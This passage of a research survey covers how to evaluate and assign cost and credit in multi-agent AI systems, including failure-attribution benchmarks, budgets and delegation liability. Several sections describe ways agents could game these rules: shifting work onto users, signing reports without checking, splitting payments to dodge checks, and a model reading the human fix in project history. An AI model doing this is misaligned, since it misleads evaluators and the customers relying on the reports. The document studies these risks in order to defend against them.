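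However, this search can miss the first mistake if that mistake was later corrected. For example, the subagent might make a mistake at message 10, which the agent corrects at message 20, before another mistake ruins the task at message 50. A check at message 32 finds nothing wrong, so the search moves on to later messages and never finds the mistake at message 10. This is harmless if the correction was complete, but the search has then found the error that mattered rather than the first error.

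### The branch that never ran

Comparing logged episodes that used subagents with episodes that didn't can be misleading, because an orchestrator doesn't create subagents at random. Suppose it creates one for every hard task and succeeds 60% of the time, and works alone on every easy task and succeeds 90% of the time. Its success rate is 30 points lower with subagents than without. But if it would have succeeded on only 40% of the hard tasks alone, subagents raised its success rate on those tasks by 20 points.

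In the orchestration survey, Zhang explains that the value of creating a subagent is the difference between two averages from the same point in an episode:

average result if it creates the subagent − average result if it doesn't.

Each episode follows only one of these branches. If the orchestrator always creates a subagent in a certain situation, the logs contain no example of what happens there without one, and more logs of the same kind won't help. The developer has to run the missing branch or make assumptions about how it would have gone.

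In some cases, the logs can't even show whether a subagent helps or hurts. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, proves this with an example that can be adapted to the billing agent. Suppose half of all tasks have some feature that the logs don't record. The orchestrator creates a subagent for exactly those tasks, and every task succeeds. Two explanations fit equally well:

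| | Tasks that used a subagent | Tasks that didn't | Average effect of a subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | Would have failed without one | Would have succeeded with one | +0.5 |
| Explanation 2 | Would have succeeded without one | Would have failed with one | −0.5 |

The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell which explanation is right.

A developer can find out what would have happened without the subagent in two practical ways. One is to return to the point of decision and run both branches, as C3 does with messages. The other is to make the orchestrator skip the subagent in a random 10% of cases. These cases cover the same kinds of situation, but some will have worse results.

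### What replay cannot restore

C3 works when the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' teams meet this condition because each agent reads only the task, fixed instructions and earlier messages. Many real agents don't meet it; for example, if the billing agent has already emailed corrected invoices to customers, restoring the transcript doesn't unsend them. Liu and Li note that replay in such cases needs a saved copy of the agent's environment as well as its text.

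Giving a model the same text again isn't exactly equivalent to continuing the original run, even without outside effects. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much their results differ. If they typically differ by 0.05, a credit of 0.03 means very little.

Several participants can also be jointly responsible for a result. Suppose a repair succeeds only if two subagents both supply information. Removing either one causes failure, so each gets a difference reward of 1. If either subagent could have supplied all the information, removing one changes nothing, and each gets 0. Counting only these two subagents, the Shapley value is 0.5 each in both cases. A developer who wants to know whether one of them could be safely removed therefore needs the difference rewards as well.

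Credit is harder still to define when the team can change during an episode. If an evaluator removes the subagent that searches for invoices, the orchestrator may create a replacement. The original then seems to have contributed nothing, even though the task required the search. If the evaluator prevents a replacement, the same subagent may seem essential. SHARP keeps the rest of the team in place and hides one subagent's work, while Yang and colleagues let the remaining agents respond. Zhang's orchestration survey lists Shapley credit for teams that change as an unsolved problem.

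Users are the hardest participants to replay. An employee who has explained the company's billing rules can't forget having done so or recover the time spent checking invoices. A user simulator can restart from the same point, but replaying it measures the simulator's contribution rather than a real user's. Evaluators can instead choose at random which episodes allow the agent to ask users for help. With 100 episodes in each group, they could estimate the user's difference reward of 0.3 to within about 0.13. This estimate is an average across episodes, so it can't show how much one employee's help was worth in a particular episode.

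### How well can automatic methods find the cause of a failure?

Replay takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible, so many researchers use a language model to read the log of a failed episode and identify which agent and which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

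For each failure, three experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgements. They discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. The agent is easier to identify because the same agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can blame the wrong message and still name the right agent.

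Newer methods trace how information moves between steps to separate the source of an error from steps that only repeat it. In one failed episode, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent left out *Demon Slayer* while comparing this ranking with a second one, which led the team to give the wrong total at step 19.

In mid-2026, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find the right step in 46.0% of failures by automatically generated teams and 29.1% of failures by a hand-designed one. By October, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had found the right agent in 72.3% of failures and the right step in 52.7% across the whole benchmark. The same language model found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it was shown the full log and asked for the cause.

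The improvement is much smaller for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. Deng and colleagues also counted how often each method came within three steps of the error. DeFA did so in 71.7% of cases and the simple method in 68.5%. With another language model, the simple method did better, with 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%.

Scores are higher still on Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark in which researchers deliberately insert an error into an episode. DeFA found the right agent in 85.4% of its text episodes and the right step in 80.3%. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tested their own method on 1,228 failures of both kinds:

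| Team that failed | Type of error | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Automatically generated teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, appears in both benchmarks. BLADE found the right step more than twice as often when researchers had inserted the error as when they hadn't. The episodes weren't otherwise matched, so some of the gap may have other causes, such as longer logs.

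Guo and colleagues also found that some of the Who&When Pro data reveals which event is the inserted error. Magentic-One keeps a second record of its orchestrator's instructions. In 636 of 811 episodes, the inserted error was the only event that didn't match this record, so a method could find the error by comparing the two copies. They removed this information before their tests.

BLADE checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. Knowing only where information came from gave mixed results. On the automatically generated teams, it raised step accuracy from 50.0% to 51.6%, and adding the checks raised accuracy to 54.0%. All of this cost an estimated $1.90 for the 1,228 episodes.

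Attributing a failure to a single decisive error is a simplification. Suppose the billing repair fails because the subagent missed a place in the code that calculates invoices and the agent didn't check the subagent's reply. Correcting either mistake would have saved the repair, but the benchmark's rule assigns blame only to the subagent, because its mistake came first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows a failure to have several causes.

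These benchmarks also contain only failed episodes, so they don't cover errors that the tests miss. Their labels usually aren't checked by correcting the supposed error in a natural failure and rerunning the rest of the task. A score of 52.7% therefore measures agreement with experts who read the logs, and they could be wrong about what would have happened if the supposed error had been corrected.

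Methods that are often wrong can still help developers. When Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past failures into advice for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6–15 points. A developer can test a suggested cause before changing anything, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a little time. Using the same diagnoses to assign liability would be much riskier, because at DeFA's accuracy on Who&When, about 28 of every 100 failures would be blamed on the wrong agent.

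## Which accounting rules could close the gap, and how could each be gamed?

Because these methods so often identify the wrong agent as the cause of a failure, they are a poor basis for scoring agents individually. An evaluator can instead score all the participants as a unit, so mistakes about who contributed what don't change the result. Before choosing an accounting rule, the evaluator therefore has to decide whether the score describes a model, an agent with its helpers, or the whole workflow, including people.

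### Choosing what to score

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) point out in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* that benchmarks for agents usually measure what a model and its harness achieve together. The harness is the software that gives the model plans, runs its tools and checks whether it has finished.

There is a good case for scoring only the whole workflow. A company that wants correct invoices pays the full bill no matter how the participants divide the work, and nobody can improve the score just by moving work to another participant. A single component's score also depends on the other components it works with. Orchestrator-8B's score on very hard academic questions fell from 37.1 to 22.0 when researchers changed its helpers.

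But the company can't tell from an overall score what to change. If a repair is too expensive, the company might need a better model, fewer subagents or clearer bug reports. The score also may not apply to another company with busier employees or contracts that don't cover the same services. Training also needs some estimate of which actions helped, which is why researchers use difference rewards and Shapley values.

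The right choice depends on the decision:

| Decision | What to score |
|---|---|
| Should employees use an agent for this work at all? | The whole workflow, compared with employees working without the agent |
| Which agent should run a job that nobody supervises? | Each agent with all its helpers |
| Which model should direct an existing set of helpers? | The whole workflow with each model in turn, keeping the helpers the same |
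| Is one subagent or service worth its price? | The whole workflow with and without it |
| What can a model do by itself? | The model with only the tools that every competitor has |

### One repair under four rules

Suppose the billing agent repairs the software and passes every test. It uses 20,000 tokens, and its five subagents use 40,000 each. An outside service charges $0.60, and the employee spends 12 minutes answering questions and checking invoices. Tokens cost $10 per million and the employee's time is worth $60 an hour.

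A second agent makes the same repair by itself. It uses 400,000 tokens and takes one minute of the employee's time.

| Rule | Agent with helpers | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | No cost recorded | No cost recorded |
| Agent's own tokens | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Inclusive accounting | $2.80 | $4.00 |
| Inclusive accounting plus user time | $14.80 | $5.00 |

The agents tie under the first rule. If the evaluator counts only each agent's own tokens, the agent with helpers looks 20 times cheaper, and it still looks cheaper when the evaluator adds the cost of the subagents and the service. When the evaluator also counts the employee's time, the agent with helpers costs almost three times as much as the agent that worked alone.

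The employee's time makes up $12 of the $14.80, so mismeasuring it by three minutes would change the total more than leaving out all five subagents.

### Charging an agent for its helpers

Inclusive accounting charges an agent with everything that its helpers, and their helpers, consume. For an agent a,

total cost(a) = own cost(a) + the total cost of each helper that a used.

The same formula applies to each helper, so if a subagent calls a tax service, the fee becomes part of the subagent's total, which is included in the agent's total. Each expense is counted once. The agent no longer gains by giving a subagent work that the agent could do itself for the same price.

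Comparisons between agents can change a lot under this rule. When Tran and Kiela gave multi-agent systems and a single agent the same number of thinking tokens, the multi-agent systems kept little of their advantage on questions that require linking facts. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) applies common accounting more broadly, comparing six multi-agent designs with a single agent using the same tasks, tools, scoring and token recording.

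Counting only some kinds of tokens can be as misleading as counting only some agents. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied how much models reasoned before acting. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much because the model reprocessed its growing history on each call. An evaluator who counted only reasoning tokens would have ranked the more expensive setting as the more efficient one.

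Even a complete token count needs a rule for text that the model has already processed, which providers often store and charge for at a lower rate. Liu and Li cite TraceLab, a study of agents' workloads in which this stored text accounted for about 59.5% of the estimated cost. Evaluators who treat it differently could report very different totals for the same run.

An agent can keep work out of an inclusive cost total by using resources that have no price, such as a person's help, a free service or an answer that somebody else paid to produce. The developer can also leave failed attempts out of the total. If each attempt costs $2.80 and one in four succeeds, each success costs $11.20 on average. Liu and Li report that on APEX-Agents, another benchmark, runs that failed or ran out of time could cost as much as successful ones.

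The evaluator should therefore start counting when the request arrives and include every attempt until somebody accepts the result or gives up. As with GCC, the evaluator should also list in the results any free helpers that contributed.

### Putting a price on the user's time

To charge for the user's time, the evaluator multiplies it by an hourly rate and adds the result to the total cost. PPP shows that penalties for user effort can change what an agent asks for.

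This rule is easy to game if the evaluator times only part of the work. An agent can finish quickly and leave repairs for the next day. It can send its questions to a colleague whose time nobody records, or ask one short question that takes an hour to answer. If the evaluator estimates time from the length of the conversation, the agent can write less and leave the user to work out what the agent meant.

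To avoid undercounting the time people spend on work the agent hands them, the evaluator can time a sample of real people, include everyone the agent contacts, and keep counting until the user has repaired and accepted the work. Waiting should be counted at a separate rate, because an employee may be able to do something else while waiting for an agent, but not while checking invoices.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind suggest occasionally giving people tasks that software could handle, so that they keep the skills they need to judge its work. A rule that puts a price on people's time would make this look like waste, but the company could record those hours as training if it decides in advance which tasks qualify.

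### Prices that are too high

An evaluator who worries about offloading may price help above its real cost. Suppose an agent needs to know how a company charges customers who switch plans. An employee could explain this in 3 minutes, worth $3, or the agent could search old records using 2.5 million tokens, worth $25. If the evaluator charges $10 a minute for the employee's time, asking adds $30 to the bill, so the agent searches the records instead. This costs the company $22 more than asking would have.

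Overcharging for delegation can also discourage an agent from using a subagent that would help. Suppose a subagent's search costs 30 cents and raises the chance of a successful repair by 20 percentage points. If a success is worth $5, the search brings in $1 on average. If the agent is charged four times the real cost, or $1.20, it works alone instead, and the company misses out on an average gain of 70 cents.

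Penalizing an agent for using help can discourage it from getting help that is worth the penalty. Jayarao and colleagues found that their model gave up translations that would have raised its total reward. After introducing a penalty, evaluators should check the agent's questions and handoffs as well as its costs. If success falls while the agent asks for less help, the penalty may be too high, or the agent may not have learned when help is worth it.

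### Making helpers share a fixed budget

A budget limits spending without putting a price on each choice. To prevent an agent from evading its limit by creating helpers, the evaluator can require

agent's own spending + budgets given to its helpers ≤ agent's budget.

All subagents, including those created by other subagents, must share the budget set for the top-level agent, so the total across every layer can't exceed it.

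In the billing task, a budget of 250,000 tokens could give the main agent 20,000 and each of the five subagents 40,000, leaving 30,000 in reserve. This budget counts all five subagents, whereas the critical-step limit for Kimi K2.5 counts only the slowest subagent in each stage.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) suggests keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve for coordination and surprises. The coordinator can divide the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each subtask, or by what the agents request, with a cap so that they don't claim too much. Unused tokens return to a shared pool. If one subagent needs only 25,000 of its 40,000 tokens, the pool grows from 30,000 to 45,000.

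Some systems check these limits only while agents are working. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks the planned budgets before the first model call, so it can catch an orchestrator that has allocated more to its subagents than it has. The system tracks six kinds of resource. When an orchestrator restarts a failed subagent, the retry uses up the orchestrator's own budget.

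The mathematics is simple, but software can still exceed the limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that Ye and Tan's system had no violations in a test on 50 topics with three agents. However, that system checks token use between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before the next check. If 5,000 tokens remain and the next call uses 20,000, the system detects the 15,000-token overrun only after the call. A developer can avoid this by reserving, before each call, the maximum number of tokens it could use.

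Another problem is that a program can copy a budget stored as a number. If an agent with 100,000 tokens left starts two subagents and each treats that balance as its own, together they can use 200,000. The same work cites Token Budgets, a system that represents a budget as an object the program can't copy or use again after giving it away. Another system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of permissions so that an agent can't use the same one twice after a crash or a retry.

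Developers and agents can evade a budget without exceeding it. A developer might split one job into two episodes, each with its own budget, or an agent running out of tokens might ask the user to finish the job. To prevent this, the budget can cover the whole request, however many episodes it takes, and count the user's minutes as well as tokens and money. A budget also gives an agent no reason to use less than the limit, so it works best together with a penalty for each unit of resources used.

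Fixed shares can also stop useful work. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let subagents pause to ask their orchestrator for a different goal, more information, other tools or a larger budget. The system's success rate was on average 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative's. The result doesn't isolate the effect of flexible budgets, because subagents could also ask for other changes. But it supports letting an orchestrator move resources during a task within a fixed overall limit.

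### Making the delegator answer for helpers' errors

The rules so far mostly count resources, so an agent could stay within budget by using helpers that use few resources but make mistakes. Google DeepMind's framework addresses this by making each agent responsible for all the work it accepts, including any work it delegates.

Suppose the billing agent hires a subagent, which then hires a tax service. The subagent checks the service's work and sends the billing agent a signed report on the work's quality and the resources the service used. The billing agent checks the subagent's own work and whether the subagent properly checked the service. If the tax calculation is wrong, the billing agent holds the subagent responsible, even if the service made the error, and the subagent can seek compensation from the service.

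For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They also suggest that helpers deposit money before starting and forfeit it if they lose a dispute. They report no experiment that tests whether these rules reduce errors.

In an evaluation, the equivalent rule deducts the harm caused by a helper's mistake from the delegator's score. Failed tests already do this crudely. The rule also counts mistakes that the tests miss but somebody later finds, such as an incorrect email to a customer.

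This gives an agent a reason to check its helpers' work when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a subagent has a 10% chance of making a mistake that would cost the company $20. A check costs 50 cents and catches 80% of such mistakes, so it prevents $1.60 of harm on average. An agent charged for the mistake would make the check, while one that isn't charged would save 50 cents by skipping it. If the subagent had only a 2% chance of making the mistake, the check would prevent 32 cents of harm on average, so even an agent charged for the mistake would skip it.

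Checks can be cheap, but they make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues added a verifier to customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, at a cost of less than a cent per episode. It rejected 83 of 137 incorrect results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. It ran only after the agent had finished, so it couldn't reverse a mistaken refund.

The obvious way for an agent to evade responsibility is to transfer it to the user. A billing agent could ask an employee to approve a long plan, then point to that approval when a subagent makes a mistake. The second option at a firebreak, asking the human for authority, makes this easy. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has little control but takes the blame. They also warn that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. An evaluator could count an approval as a transfer of responsibility only if the user had the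 information and time to make a real decision, and could count the user's time against the agent.

An agent could also sign a favourable report without checking anything. Independent checks on a random sample of reports would make this risky, and evaluators could correct scores later for mistakes that take weeks to appear. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents that depend on their reputation may accept only easy jobs. Evaluators should therefore compare agents on the same tasks or adjust scores for difficulty.

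Counting every failure against the delegator is fair when a customer wants to know how well the complete system works, but training on that score can penalize an orchestrator for failures it didn't cause. In Feng and colleagues' training method, a model examines why a subagent asked for a change. Training then corrects the orchestrator if its instructions were unclear, but not if the user changed the task. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formal rule for dividing responsibility for errors among the agents in a chain. Such methods can guide training while the overall score still counts each error in full.

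### The legal rule on subagents

Agency law has long dealt with similar chains of people. It covers relationships in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of this law in the United States, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal, and "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal" (section 3.15).

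The section also requires an agent to have actual or apparent authority before it appoints a subagent. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent usually has this authority only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if an emergency leaves no time to ask. By analogy, an employee who gives a billing agent access to private customer records hasn't necessarily agreed to let it send them to an outside tax service. An evaluation based on this rule would penalise an unauthorised handoff even if the service made no mistakes.

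Under section 3.15, a subagent is an agent of the original principal as well as of the agent that appointed it. This is a useful difference from DeepMind's framework, in which the party at the top of the chain has no contract with the helper at the bottom and relies on reports from the agent in between. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report important facts only to the agent that created it or also to the human. The legal rule favours telling the human too. If a subagent finds that thousands of customers have been overcharged, the employee shouldn't depend on the main agent to pass this on.

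But the comparison fails in several ways when the agents are software. In law, an agent must be a person or an organisation that can have rights and obligations, and software is neither. According to an article in the JOLT Digest, from Harvard's technology law journal, agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human agent also agrees to act under the principal's control, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software makes no such agreement.

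Legal penalties also affect AI agents differently than people. A person who may have to pay for a subagent's mistake has a reason to choose the subagent carefully. Kolt argues that AI agents don't necessarily care about money, and that their failures often come from a lack of competence, which a penalty can't fix. Giving them a financial interest could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Training can still make a model more careful by lowering its reward, but that doesn't compensate the customer.

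It may not be obvious which person or company has to pay that compensation. The basic legal relationship has one principal and one agent. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who builds the agent all influence what an AI agent does. Any of them might have caused the billing agent to choose a bad subagent.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recommends using agency law as a list of harms to prevent, without applying its rules directly to software. Engineers can often prevent those harms in other ways. For example, a developer can give a subagent read-only access to invoices instead of threatening to penalize it for changing them. Similarly, making a delegator responsible in an evaluation determines how the score is calculated, not who is legally liable.

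### Running the task again with less help

Even an accurate bill doesn't show whether the help was necessary. Sun, Kwon and colleagues compare reasoning effort to services where buyers can't tell, even afterwards, how much they needed. For example, a driver may see that a repaired car works without knowing whether it needed the new part.

GPT-5.6-sol solved some software problems from SWE-Bench Pro at every effort setting. On those problems, raising the effort from low to extra-high increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 without changing whether it solved them. Nobody could have identified these problems in advance, but an agent can start with low effort and increase it only after a failed check. This approach matched or beat the highest setting on every benchmark and usually cost less with the proprietary models.

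Removing a source of help can also show that somebody else did the work. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could search the project's history and find the human developer's fix. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol read this fix in 75.0% of tasks. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The human developer was an uncounted party by the definition used here.

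Sometimes it is better to replace help than to remove it, because an agent that does worse without a written plan may have needed the plan's advice or may simply have responded to having less text. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared real plans with the same number of shuffled words from the company's policies. In 265 matched pairs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 13.36 points, so even this many pairs left a lot of uncertainty.

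An agent can undermine these comparisons by getting help elsewhere. After losing access to the project history, GPT-5.6-sol tried to look up answers online in 68.2% of tasks, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. Otherwise, the researchers might have underestimated the importance of the history.

Developers can also choose the comparison that suits them. To make a service look valuable, they could remove it but leave in the instructions to use it, so that the agent wastes time on failed calls. To make the agent look independent, they could remove only one of two subagents that do the same job. An evaluator can reduce these problems by choosing the comparison before seeing any results, blocking obvious substitutes and giving the agent a fair chance to work without the helper. The agent should also be able to spend the money saved by removing the helper on other attempts. Liu and Li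 similarly argue that evaluators should compare a repair with spending the same amount on a fresh attempt.

These extra runs are too expensive to repeat for every helper in every episode, but a random sample is enough to estimate an average.

### Recording who asked for what

All these rules need a record of who did the work and who requested it. For part of the billing repair, the log could look like this:

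| Who acted | At whose request | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | Employee | 20,000 tokens |
| Third subagent | Billing agent | 40,000 tokens |
| Tax service | Third subagent | $0.60 |
| Employee | Billing agent | 12 minutes |

The second column lets an evaluator trace the service's fee back to the billing agent. The last row is unusual because a person in this log can receive a request as well as make one. Liu and Li describe a tool, ClawTrace, that already links the tokens and delays of model calls, tool calls and subagents to whatever started them.

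A log can also record whether a request was authorised. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework that makes every transfer of authority verifiable. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a human owner issues a single agent a credential that grants specific permissions for a limited time. The owner can cancel the credential early if the agent misbehaves.

A signed log can still be false or incomplete. The signature shows which agent wrote "all invoices checked", but not whether it checked them. Agents might also influence each other without a formal request, as happened when supposedly isolated agents shared information during an evaluation. And if several agents use the same password, the log may attribute one agent's work to another.

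Evaluators can make evasion harder by having the surrounding system write the log, so that agents can't edit it, and by comparing the log with bills from model providers. They can also block calls that lack a valid credential. These records won't show human work done away from the computer, so evaluators would still have to ask people about it or observe them.

Complete logs can expose private data and trade secrets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to show that a helper did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but these proofs add delay and require more computation. Their framework also needs features that current standards for connecting agents don't provide. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, one standard, MCP, can only allow or refuse access. Another, A2A, has no cryptographic way to verify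 results.

Some handoffs are too small to justify these checks. If a handoff saves 10 cents and the checks cost 20, the agent should do the work itself or skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting short, predictable and unimportant tasks bypass the formal process. But they expect agents that compete on price to drop expensive safety checks, so they would make some checks compulsory for tasks such as financial transactions. An agent could try to avoid those checks by splitting a large payment into many small ones, so any exemption should depend on the combined amount.

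### One number or several

A company can add all these costs together, but the total may hide who pays them. Suppose a developer changes the billing agent so that it uses $2 less computing and takes 2 more minutes of the employee's time. At $60 an hour, the total doesn't change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and services | $2.80 | $0.80 |
| Employee's time | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
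| Total at $30 an hour | $8.80 | $7.80 |
| Total at $60 an hour | $14.80 | $14.80 |
| Total at $120 an hour | $26.80 | $28.80 |

If the developer pays for the computing and the customer pays the employee, the change moves $2 of cost from the developer to the customer. The combined score doesn't change at $60 an hour, but it improves or worsens at other wages, even though the agent's behavior is the same. Liu and Li recommend reporting the original measurements before combining them, so that readers can see such transfers.

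The same problem arises with mistakes. Zhang and colleagues value a change to a harness as

V × (increase in success rate) + L × (reduction in false passes) − added cost,

where V is the value of a success, a false pass is a wrong result that the system accepts, and L is the loss from each one. Suppose a plan raises the success rate by 7 points and a verifier prevents false passes in 36 episodes out of 100, roughly the effects in their study. Ignore their costs and any other effects. If a success is worth $10 and a false pass loses $1, the plan is worth 70 cents per episode and the verifier 36 cents. If a false pass loses $5, the verifier is worth $1.80 and becomes the better choice.

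A single number is useful because training usually needs one reward and a buyer eventually has to choose one agent. A table of separate costs lets a developer advertise whichever column looks best. An evaluator can prevent some of this by publishing the table with a total and the prices used to calculate it. Readers can then substitute their own prices. They can also reject any agent that is worse than another in every column, which requires no prices.

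### What current leaderboards count

Some benchmarks already record much of what inclusive accounting needs. According to Liu and Li's survey, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, logs success, dollar cost, tokens, calls and running time, and links them to particular attempts and commands. APEX-Agents logs steps, tool calls and tokens over repeated runs.

These records could still omit nested calls, because a subagent's work may not appear in the main agent's transcript. A leaderboard's token total is complete only if its log includes the tokens that subagents and outside services use for each request. The survey doesn't establish that either benchmark logs these tokens.

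Human work is more clearly missing. Many benchmarks give an agent one request and let it finish without interruption, so there are no human interventions to count. They also leave out later review and correction. GDPval estimates the time experts spend reviewing and redoing work, but it doesn't track the help a user gives during the task. τ²-Bench includes a simulated user, but that user's effort doesn't affect the success score.

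Liu and Li add that few leaderboards keep the test environments, model details and replayable logs needed to investigate a result. Without these, a customer comparing the two billing agents might see that both succeeded, one with 20,000 tokens and the other with 400,000, but have no way to find the five subagents or the employee's 12 minutes.
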